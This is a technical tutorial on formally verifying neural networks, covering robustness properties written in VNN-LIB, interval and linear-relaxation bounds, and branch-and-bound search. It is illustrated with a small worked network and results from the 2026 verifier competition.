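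### Why research centres on local robustness

Most research on neural network verification is about local robustness rather than any of these properties. Alberti and colleagues explain that local robustness is still well defined for images and text, where the task itself is often too hard to specify.

Writing down a local robustness property requires only an example, a measure of distance and a radius. A set of 10,000 test images therefore yields 10,000 properties with almost no human work, and researchers can use the same ones to compare verifiers and training methods. Local robustness also addresses a real fault, since attackers can often change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that people don't see the difference. Ordinary sensor noise can have a similar effect, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives this as its motivation.

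The main objection is that a stable answer may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues note that a robustness certificate only gives a distance within which the label doesn't change. If an attacker has already altered the image, the network may give the wrong label a certificate that looks like any other. Comparing against the true label, as Kaulen and colleagues do, solves this on test data. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always outputs the same label gets a certified accuracy of just 10 percent. But in operation nobody knows the true label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may give users a false sense of security.

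Coverage is the other big weakness. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the regions that can be verified around the training images contain 0 percent of the test images. Making the regions larger doesn't solve this. In one of their examples, the network misreads an altered image that is 0.2 away from a training image of a 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary test image of a 1 is further away, so any region around the training image that is big enough to include the test image also includes the misread one, and the property is false.

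A proof for one image is therefore of little use on its own. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers want to know about all the relevant regions. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, add that rejecting a network over a single counterexample can also be too harsh. It may be reasonable to accept a network that fails only on inputs that almost never occur, so they propose bounding the probability of a failure instead.

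Local robustness is most convincing when the perturbation occurs in practice and has a known size, such as the noise of a particular camera. Otherwise, it mainly measures how well a network and a verifier work together. If a property of the task itself is available, local robustness is a poor substitute for it.

### Writing the property in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the standard language for giving properties to neural network verifiers. The property goes in a text file, while the network itself is in a separate file, normally in a format called ONNX. After a line with the version number, a file for property 3 of ACAS Xu could look like this:

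```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 1500.0) (<= X[0] 1800.0)))    ; distance
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.06)  (<= X[1] 0.06)))      ; angle
(assert (and (>= X[2] 3.10)   (<= X[2] 3.141592)))  ; heading
(assert (and (>= X[3] 980.0)  (<= X[3] 1200.0)))    ; own speed
(assert (and (>= X[4] 960.0)  (<= X[4] 1200.0)))    ; intruder speed

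(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
```

Y[0] is the score for COC. The operators come first, so `(<= Y[0] Y[1])` means Y[0] ≤ Y[1].

Property 3 requires that COC does not have the lowest score, but the last assertion in the file is that it does, because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. The verifier searches for an input that makes every assertion true. If it finds one, it returns "sat" (satisfiable) and the property is refuted. If it proves that there is none, it returns "unsat" and the property is proved.

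The writer has to do this reversal by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, and it is easy to get wrong. The reverse of "the advice is COC or weak left" is that neither has the lowest score. The reverse of local robustness with ten classes is that at least one of the nine wrong labels scores as high as the right one or higher.

A mistake in the input region can be worse, because it can produce a false proof. Property 6 of ACAS Xu covers intruders that are well to the left (θ ≥ 0.7) or well to the right (θ ≤ −0.7). If the writer types "and" instead of "or", the region is empty, because no angle satisfies both conditions. The verifier then finds no counterexample and returns "unsat", whatever the network does. A simple precaution is to delete the assertions about the output and run the verifier again, which should now return "sat". If it still returns "unsat", the region is empty.

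Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB language had no formal definition, and verifiers accepted incompatible dialects. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. It was also verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but about two thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the language an exact grammar and meaning, which they checked with a proof assistant. The new version also lets a file refer to several networks, to networks with several inputs or outputs, and to values inside a network. A relational property can now look like this, for a network that estimates how many rows have a value between two limits:

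```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (and (>= C[0] 0.0) (<= C[0] A[0])))
(assert (<= A[0] A[1]))
(assert (and (<= A[1] C[1]) (<= C[1] 100.0)))
(assert (< D[0] B[0]))
```

The second query, from C[0] to C[1], contains the first, from A[0] to A[1]. A counterexample is a pair of queries in which the wider one gets the lower estimate. The line `(equal-to f)` means that g is the same network as f. `(isomorphic-to f)` would mean that g has the same structure but possibly different weights, as after retraining. Both lines help a verifier reuse results about one network for the other. Before version 2.0, people had to merge the two copies into one large network, so the file they verified was not the file they deployed.

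The word `real`, another addition, lets the verifier ignore rounding at the writer's own risk. Writers who don't accept that risk can name the exact number format, such as `float32`.

The new version was adopted quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. The competition also included new relational properties for ACAS Xu, which were available only in that version.

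### Choosing the radius

A robustness property needs a value for its radius, ε. The radius should be at least as large as the changes that occur in practice, such as measured sensor noise, but small enough that no change within it alters the right answer. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, the radius has to be below D/2, because otherwise some image halfway between them would need both labels. For example, if noise changes a pixel by up to 0.02 and the closest pair of images with different labels is 0.3 apart, the radius should be at least 0.02 and below 0.15.

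If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier that is robust within a radius of 0.5 around every test image must therefore give them all the same label.

One radius may not suit all inputs. Katz and colleagues tested five points on an ACAS Xu network. At three of them, the advice stayed the same for all changes up to 0.1, while at another the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05. They expected engineers to need to set the acceptable radius for each point individually.

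But researchers often choose a radius because it makes a good challenge for verifiers. For the power-grid benchmark, the designers adjusted the size of the perturbation and the permitted violation according to whether a standard attack easily found a counterexample. That is sensible in a competition, but on a real grid the permitted violation has to depend on what the equipment can withstand. In another benchmark, the property covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera shakes far more than that, so the proof would be of little practical use.

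A property can also be written in the wrong units. Many programs rescale an image before passing it to the network, and Alberti and colleagues note that the network file usually doesn't include this step. If the program divides each pixel value by 0.25, a change of 2/255, or about 0.008, in the image becomes a change of about 0.031 at the network's input. Someone who writes 0.008 in the VNN-LIB file gets a proof for a region only a quarter as wide as intended in every direction.

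### When the region does not match the meaning

Even a carefully chosen radius only approximates the property people want, which is that inputs with the same meaning get the same answer. Geng and colleagues ask whether an image and a cropped version of it are similar, and whether two sentences are the same if they differ by one synonym. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of this kind of similarity. Moving a picture one pixel to the left can change many pixel values by a large amount, which puts the shifted picture outside the region being checked even though no person would care about the difference.

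The opposite error is more dangerous. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes attacks that change what an image shows but keep it inside a region where the classifier is provably robust. In these cases, the proof is correct but guarantees the wrong answer. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained for this kind of robustness were more vulnerable to such attacks than ordinary classifiers.

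With text, the region is even harder to interpret. The chatbot benchmark first uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. Its designers generate many rewordings of a sentence, compute their embeddings, and take the smallest box that contains them all. The property requires the classifier to give every point in the box the same label. But some points in the box may correspond to no sentence, and others to a sentence with a different meaning. A rewording that nobody generated may be outside the box. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between the verified numbers and the real-world objects they stand for the *embedding gap*.

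One remedy is to describe the changes directly. For a benchmark on slanted handwriting, researchers put a second network in front of the classifier. This network takes an image and a few numbers that control the slant, and produces the slanted image. The input region is a range of those numbers, which is much closer to what people mean by "the same digit, written at an angle". The proof covers only the images that the second network can produce, so its usefulness depends on how well those images represent real slanted handwriting.

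Geng and colleagues define the region by which of the classifier's neurons are on and which are off. They record these states for the training images of one digit and keep the neurons that are nearly always in the same state. The region consists of all images that produce this pattern. Of the 980 test images of a zero, 967 fit the loosest pattern for zero, but so do 20 images of other digits. With a slightly stricter pattern, 775 zeros fit and only one other digit does. Verified patterns covered up to 84 percent of the test images, compared with 0 percent for regions around training images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) removes as many neurons from the pattern as possible while the proof still succeeds, which makes the region larger.

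This solves much of the coverage problem, but the region now depends on the network being tested. If the network has learned to treat two different things alike, both can fall in the same region, and the proof will cover the mistake too. Geng and colleagues show a test image that fits the verified pattern for 1 but is labeled 7, and they present it as evidence that labels can be imperfect. The proof guarantees only that the network will classify the image as a 1, so someone has to look at the image to decide whether the label is wrong.

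## Computing a first upper and lower bound

A verifier usually begins with bounds that take little computing time, and does more expensive work only if they leave the property undecided. The two cheapest methods are interval arithmetic and linear relaxation. They are easiest to compare on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

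h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

This network is the first part of an example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019). We can find its true range by checking the four on/off patterns. If both neurons are on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. If only one is on, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if both are off, y is 0. None of these can exceed 2, and y reaches 2 at (1, 1). Its smallest value is 0, for example at (0, 0). Larger networks have too many patterns to check, so a verifier needs another way to bound the output.

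### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic runs the network on ranges instead of numbers. Each operation has its own rule:

| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] | [0, 1] + [2, 5] = [2, 6] |
| Product | From the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd | [−1, 1] × [−3, −2] = [−3, 3] |
| ReLU | [max(0, a), max(0, b)] | ReLU([−2, 2]) = [0, 2] |

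The product rule needs all four combinations because a negative factor can turn a lower end into an upper one. In most layers one factor is a fixed weight, so a negative weight swaps the two ends, as in −2 × [1, 3] = [−6, −2]. The ReLU rule works because ReLU never falls when its input rises. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the same rule for other rising functions such as the sigmoid. Each rule is sound, so applying them in sequence is sound too.

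In the small network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2], so their sum lies in [0, 4]. The lower bound of 0 is exact, but the upper bound of 4 is twice the true maximum.

The error comes from the last addition. h₁ can reach 2 only if x₂ = 1, and h₂ can reach 2 only if x₂ = −1, so they can't both be 2 at once. The intervals don't capture this because each describes only one quantity, not how it relates to the others. The simplest case is x − x for x in [0, 1]. The answer is always 0, but the rules give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

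Interval bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small classifier that is robust over its whole input region. The wrong label's score minus the right label's score is never above −0.3. A proof of robustness needs an upper bound below zero on this difference, but the interval bound is 0.6.

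Scientists used interval arithmetic to track measurement errors long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Several papers in 2018, including *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, brought it to network verification, where researchers call it interval bound propagation (IBP).

### Two lines around a ReLU

A linear relaxation keeps some of the relation between a neuron's input and its output. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and its output is 0. The verifier has to approximate only when l < 0 < u, which it does by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines.

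The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, which gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The inequality holds for negative z because the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 0, since z ≥ l. For z ≥ 0, the left side is z. Multiplying both sides by u − l and cancelling uz leaves −lz ≤ −lu, which is true because −l is positive and z ≤ u. No straight line gives a tighter upper bound, because any such line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u.

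The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. If z is negative, αz is at most 0, and if z is positive, αz is at most z, so the line never rises above the ReLU.

Two well-known methods, DeepPoly by Singh and colleagues and CROWN by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*), use these lines. Both choose whichever slope, 0 or 1, leaves less area between the lines, which is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 if it is smaller.

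Using both lower lines would be more precise, but an expression containing p such neurons would then have 2^p possible lower bounds, one for each way of choosing the lines. Singh and colleagues therefore keep only one line for each neuron.

The lines have to be valid bounds for the exact activation function the network uses. Some networks use a variant of ReLU that outputs az for negative z, where a is a small positive number learned in training. With a = 0.25, an input of −1 gives −0.25, but a lower line of slope 0 would wrongly imply an output of at least 0. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, prove that the lower line's slope has to be between a and 1.

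### Substituting backwards

In the small network, both hidden neurons have inputs between −2 and 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1 for each. Putting these lines into the formula for y gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2.

Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. This is tighter than the interval bound because x₂ cancelled out. It could cancel only because we kept h₁ and h₂ as expressions in the inputs and substituted numbers at the end.

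CROWN and DeepPoly do the same in networks of any depth:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron by one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, use the upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line if it is negative. For a lower bound, do the reverse.
3. Write each neuron's input as a weighted sum of the layer before, and collect the terms.
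4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Find the largest or smallest value of this linear function over the input region.

The last step is easy when every input has its own range. The maximum occurs when each input with a positive coefficient takes its highest value and each input with a negative coefficient takes its lowest.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs bounds on every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It computes them by running the same procedure on each hidden layer in order, starting with the first.

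The lower bound on y depends on the slopes. With slope 0 for both neurons, y ≥ 0, which is exact. With slope 1, y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. Here u equals |l|, so both slopes give the same area. DeepPoly breaks the tie by taking slope 0, and CROWN by taking slope 1. A small area therefore does not guarantee a good bound. A verifier can also compute the interval bound, which is 0 here, and keep the better of the two.

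The choice of quantity to bound also matters. In the full example by Singh and colleagues, the network goes on to compute r = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and two scores, s₁ = y + r + 1 and s₂ = r, and the property to verify is that s₁ is always larger than s₂. Bounding the scores separately gives 1 to 5.5 for s₁ and 0 to 2 for s₂. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the property. But if the verifier starts from the difference s₁ − s₂, r cancels and leaves y + 1, which is at least 1, which proves the property. For local robustness, it is therefore better to bound the margin between scores directly than to bound each label's score.

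### What the two methods cost

Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) puts it at two passes through the network, and *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) at four. Either figure can be right, depending on how the program stores each interval. A program that stores the two ends needs four matrix multiplications per layer, because it treats positive and negative weights separately, while one that stores the midpoint and half-width needs two.

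Linear relaxation takes much more computation than interval arithmetic. In a network with m layers of n neurons, substituting backwards from one neuron takes up to about mn² operations, roughly as many as running the whole network. The verifier has to do this for all mn neurons, which brings the total to O(m²n³), the figure Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. For four layers of 1,024 neurons, mn is about 4,000, so linear relaxation takes thousands of times as many operations as interval arithmetic.

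That is still practical for networks of moderate size. On one processor core, CROWN found a provable radius in an average of 3.6 seconds per image for a network of that size, and in about a minute for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. Zhang and colleagues say that Reluplex, which computes the exact radius, can take several hours for a network with 300 neurons.

On graphics processors, memory can be a tighter limit than time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, ran CROWN on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The layer's weights used about 4 gigabytes of memory, but bounding the output for 2,048 inputs at once required almost 27 gigabytes.

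The two methods also combine well. A verifier can use intervals to find neurons that are always on or always off, or it can stop the backward substitution at some layer and use that layer's numerical bounds. Both shortcuts save time, but stopping early makes the final bounds looser.

### When a bound is tight enough

Bounds are *tight enough* when they fall on one side of the threshold that matters for the decision, however large the remaining gap. Three properties of the small network show the difference:

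| Property | True? | Intervals (y ≤ 4) | Relaxation (y ≤ 3) | Output at (1, 1) (y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y is at most 3.5 | Yes | Unknown | Proved | Unknown |
| y is at most 2.5 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| y is at most 1.5 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Refuted |

The relaxation's bound of 3 is well above the true maximum of 2, but computing a tighter bound for the first property would waste computing time. If the threshold were 5, even the interval bound would be tight enough. Running the network once settles the third property.

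The second property is the hard one, because the threshold lies between the largest output found, 2, and the best upper bound, 3. Choosing different lines can't lower the upper bound on y, because it uses only the two upper lines, which are already as low as possible. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use the term "convex relaxation barrier" for this limit on methods that relax each neuron separately. To prove that y is at most 2.5, a verifier has to consider the two neurons together or split the problem into cases.

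Le and colleagues proved that a network that reconstructs images from a radio signal has an average error per pixel of at most 0.128 for a given range of disturbances. The worst error they saw in tests with real radios was 0.082. If an engineer can accept an error of 0.15, the bound is tight enough. If the limit is 0.1, neither the proof nor the tests show whether the network meets it.

### Why deep networks and large regions give loose bounds

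Each layer of interval arithmetic starts from the boxes that the previous layer produced, so the errors multiply. Suppose we remove the ReLUs from the small network and apply its first layer, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), ten times in a row. Two applications turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), so after ten the true range of each output is −32 to 32. But interval arithmetic gives −1,024 to 1,024, because its intervals double in width at every layer. Mao and colleagues prove that in networks without ReLUs and with random starting weights, the ratio of the true width to the interval width shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. It also shrinks as the layers get wider, but more slowly.

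Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect on three published networks from VNN-COMP 2022 that read handwritten digits, with every pixel free to change by 0.02. To spread the work over two graphics processors, they replaced some of CROWN's bounds on hidden neurons with interval bounds. They then compared the resulting output bounds with those of ordinary CROWN:

| Network | Largest drop in a lower bound | Largest rise in an upper bound |
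|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 neurons | 0 (apart from rounding) | 0 (apart from rounding) |
| 4 layers of 256 neurons | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 6 layers of 256 neurons | 792 | 750 |

The shallowest network's bounds agree because it needed no replacements. All the bounds are sound, but a lower bound that is hundreds too low is very unlikely to prove robustness.

CROWN's own bounds also get looser with depth, because loose values of l and u in one layer push the lines in the next layer further apart. For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues could prove an average radius of 0.026 for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.010 for one with four. Some of that drop may be because the four-layer network is less robust.

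The size of the input region affects the two methods differently. In a small region of the two-input network, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, both neurons are always on, so the relaxation is exact and gives y = 2x₁, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Intervals give 0.6 to 1.4, which is twice as wide, and they stay twice as wide however small we make the region around the same centre. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes the general behaviour, in which the looseness of the intervals tends to a fixed ratio as the region shrinks, and this ratio can be greater than 1.

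As the region grows, the relaxation loses precision because more neurons can be either on or off and the error at each one grows. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the error is −lu/(u − l). This error is about 0.1 for a neuron whose input ranges from −0.1 to 2, and 1 for a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 2. If both inputs of the small network range from −2 to 2, the relaxation gives y ≤ 6 while the true maximum is 4, so the gap doubles from 1 to 2.

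A region can also be larger than necessary because it ignores relations between the inputs. In the radio system that Le and colleagues studied, an error in the receiver's channel estimate rotates all the transmitted symbols by the same unknown angle. An input region that gives every symbol its own interval includes impossible signals in which each symbol has turned by a different angle. The researchers instead added a layer that computes all the rotated symbols from two numbers and passes them to the network. For their largest model, this lowered the median error bound from 0.46 to 0.27. With angles of up to 10 degrees, they could certify 192 cases instead of 19.

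Some looseness in interval bounds is unavoidable. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true property of those points that interval arithmetic can't prove.

Developers can train a network so that interval bounds work well on it. During training, they compute the interval bound on the worst-case error and adjust the weights to reduce it. Mao and colleagues found that this training makes the interval bounds nearly as tight as the best possible boxes. It has also given better results than training with more precise bounds, apparently because those are harder to optimise. However, the network is less accurate on ordinary inputs, because tight interval bounds severely restrict its weights.

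## Tightening the bounds until they settle the question

Linear relaxation proved that the output y of the small two-input network never exceeds 3, and running the network at (1, 1) gave 2, so the property "y is at most 2.5" is still undecided. To settle it, a verifier can optimise the free slopes of the relaxation, constrain several neurons jointly, add cutting planes, or split the problem into cases. These methods are listed roughly in order of increasing computation, and most tools start with the ones that need the least.

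### Optimising the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly give each lower line a slope α of 0 or 1, but the best slope can lie in between and depends on the quantity being bounded. For example, the input z = x₁ + x₂ to the small network's first hidden neuron lies between −2 and 2. To bound h₁ − 0.5z from below, we can replace h₁ with αz, which gives (α − 0.5)z, whose minimum is −2|α − 0.5|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give a bound of −1, while slope 0.5 gives 0, the exact minimum of h₁ − 0.5z.

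The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It computes a bound, works out how a small change in each slope would affect it, adjusts the slopes to improve it, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far. In the small network, the search can raise CROWN's lower bound on y from −2 to the exact value, 0.

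Each step of the search takes at least as much computation as computing the bounds once. The search also uses memory, because a neuron can have a different slope for each quantity that the verifier bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that when a verifier combines slope optimisation with case splitting, these slopes fill the graphics processor's memory more than the network's weights do.

In deeper networks, better slopes can improve upper bounds too, but in the small network the upper bound on y stays at 3.

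### Constraining several neurons together

A verifier could keep both lower lines and the upper line for every neuron and solve the whole problem with linear programming. The three lines form a triangle, which is the tightest convex shape around the graph of a ReLU. The bound is still y ≤ 3, because the triangle allows each hidden neuron to output 1.5 at the input (1, 0). Each neuron actually receives 1 and outputs 1 there, so y is 2.

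No linear constraint on a single neuron can exclude that 1.5, because the upper line is already as low as possible. This is the convex relaxation barrier, which Hadi Salman and colleagues described in 2019.

A constraint on both neurons at once can get past the barrier. In the small network, y = h₁ + h₂ is never more than x₁ + 1. Because y is a convex function of the inputs, y − x₁ − 1 is largest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. At (1, 1) and (1, −1), y and x₁ + 1 are both 2, and at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) they are both 0. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 2, which proves the property.

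The difficulty is the number of possible constraints. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more. According to Shmuel and Katz, earlier methods either compute joint bounds for every neuron, solve computationally demanding integer programs, or need some case splitting first. Their *partial multi-neuron relaxation* computes joint bounds for only a few neurons. It chooses them with the rules verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split, since those rules are designed to find neurons whose own relaxation is too loose. The other neurons keep their ordinary lines.

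Shmuel and Katz added the method to the Marabou verifier and tested it on local robustness for networks that read handwritten digits. Marabou solved 49 percent more problems with the method than without it, and its running time fell by 17 percent. They compared the method only with others inside Marabou, so the gain over the strongest current verifiers is unknown.

### Cutting planes

A *cutting plane* is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. For example, the inequality y ≤ x₁ + 1 removes the false point where both neurons output 1.5.

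Other cutting planes come from cases the verifier has already settled. Give each neuron a variable s that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it's off. The relaxation lets s take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that turn neuron A on and neuron B off. Any counterexample must then have A off or B on, which we can write as s_A ≤ s_B. This constraint excludes false points such as s_A = 0.9 and s_B = 0.2, and the tighter bounds can save work in cases the verifier hasn't reached yet.

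Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe two tools that learn from settled cases. BICCOS, an extension of the verifier α,β-CROWN, turns implications from these cases into cutting planes. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from programs that solve logic problems. When it finds a combination of on and off neurons that can't occur, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

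### Branch and bound

Splitting a problem into cases is the only one of these methods that always gives an answer if it has enough time. The usual algorithm is called *branch and bound*:

1. Put the original problem on a list.
2. Take a problem off the list and compute a bound for it.
3. If the bound proves the property, drop the problem.
4. If it doesn't, run the network on the input where the relaxation reaches its worst value. If the real output breaks the property, return "refuted".
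5. Otherwise, choose a neuron that can be either on or off. Split the problem into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off, and put both on the list.
6. Go back to step 2. When the list is empty, return "proved".

For the small network and the property "y is at most 2.5", the algorithm needs five bounds:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | Undecided |
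| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 3 | Undecided |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Proved |

Where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, h₁ is 0 and only h₂ needs a relaxation. Where x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, the bound is still 3, reached at (1, 1), where the line for h₂ allows h₂ to be 1 although its real value is 0. Splitting this case on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the error. The three proved cases cover every input, so the property holds.

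The algorithm always finishes, because once every neuron in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there and the verifier can compute its exact maximum. With n neurons there may be 2^n such cases. In practice, the bounds settle most cases long before every neuron is fixed. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports trees of 163 cases for one network that reads handwritten digits and 2,535 for another.

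To get good bounds, the verifier has to use the conditions that define each case. In the last row of the table, y = 2x₁. If we ignore the conditions, x₁ could be −1 and the lower bound on y is −2. But x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least 0 in this case, so subtracting nonnegative multiples of them can only lower the value:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, everything on the right cancels and the bound is 0, which is exact. The β-CROWN method improves these multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. It doesn't need to solve a separate linear program for each case, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once.

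### How the order of splitting decides the running time

A verifier can also split the range of an input. Suppose it halves the small network's input ranges at zero. If it splits x₁ first, it gets y ≤ 1.33 for the half with x₁ ≤ 0, which is low enough to prove the property there. It gets y ≤ 2.67 for the other half, so it splits that half on x₂ and gets y ≤ 2.5 in both parts, which is just low enough. That makes three final cases. If it splits x₂ first, it gets y ≤ 2.67 in both halves and has to split each of them on x₁, which makes four final cases.

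In large networks, poor choices of split can make a proof much longer. A split that doesn't improve any bound leaves two copies of the same problem, so ten such splits at the start would turn a proof with three cases into one with 3,072. Verifiers therefore estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound before choosing one. Input splitting works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, halving every range once would produce 2^3072 boxes, so verifiers usually split neurons instead.

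The order in which the verifier examines open cases also matters, especially when the property is false, because a single counterexample ends the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two open cases whose bounds miss the threshold by 1.8 and by 2. Ordinary branch and bound examines cases in the order they arose and finds a counterexample after seven. The paper's tool, Oliva, starts with the case that misses by 2, because a worse bound suggests a real violation, and finds a counterexample after five.

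In tests on 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing tools on those involving handwritten digits and up to 80 times as fast on those involving small colour photographs. The gains were largest for false properties, because when a property is true the verifier has to settle every case, and changing the order saves little time.

When a property is true, the verifier can save time by not computing a bound for every case. Bounds usually improve with every split, so each path through the tree has a point where the property first becomes provable. Ordinary branch and bound finds this point by computing a bound after every split. Ren and colleagues make several splits at once, then search backwards if they have gone further than necessary. On 500 problems, this cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent. The method relies on splits seldom making bounds worse. With optimised slopes,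 a split sometimes does make the bound worse, because the new search may settle on less suitable slopes. But Ren and colleagues found that in at least 96.6 percent of the steps from a case to one of its halves, the bound stayed the same or improved.

### The best verifiers in 2026

Each task in VNN-COMP 2026, the latest round of the yearly contest between verifiers, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. The organisers rescaled the points so the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which gave every benchmark the same weight. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and there was no bonus for speed. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, and the extended track had six that fewer teams had voted for.

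Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top five of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Regular track (maximum 2,400) | Extended track (maximum 600) | Regular tasks solved (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 600.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 574.0 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 478.0 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | Did not enter | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 271.3 | 1,991 |

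α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes, cutting planes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It also won every year from 2021 to 2024.

Vibecheck is more surprising because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It solved only 56 fewer tasks than α,β-CROWN, which several research groups have developed over many years, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck. Most of its methods were already known, although Wehbe and Bak describe its branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". AI can evidently turn published verification methods into a tool nearly as good as the best one.

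The results of another entrant, SuperSimple, show how much the more computationally intensive methods add. It looks for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if these fail, without ever splitting the problem into smaller ones.

| Benchmark | Properties proved by SuperSimple | Properties proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | 120 | 121 |
| Slanted handwriting | 53 | 64 |
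| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| Chatbot and medical text | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0 | 127 |

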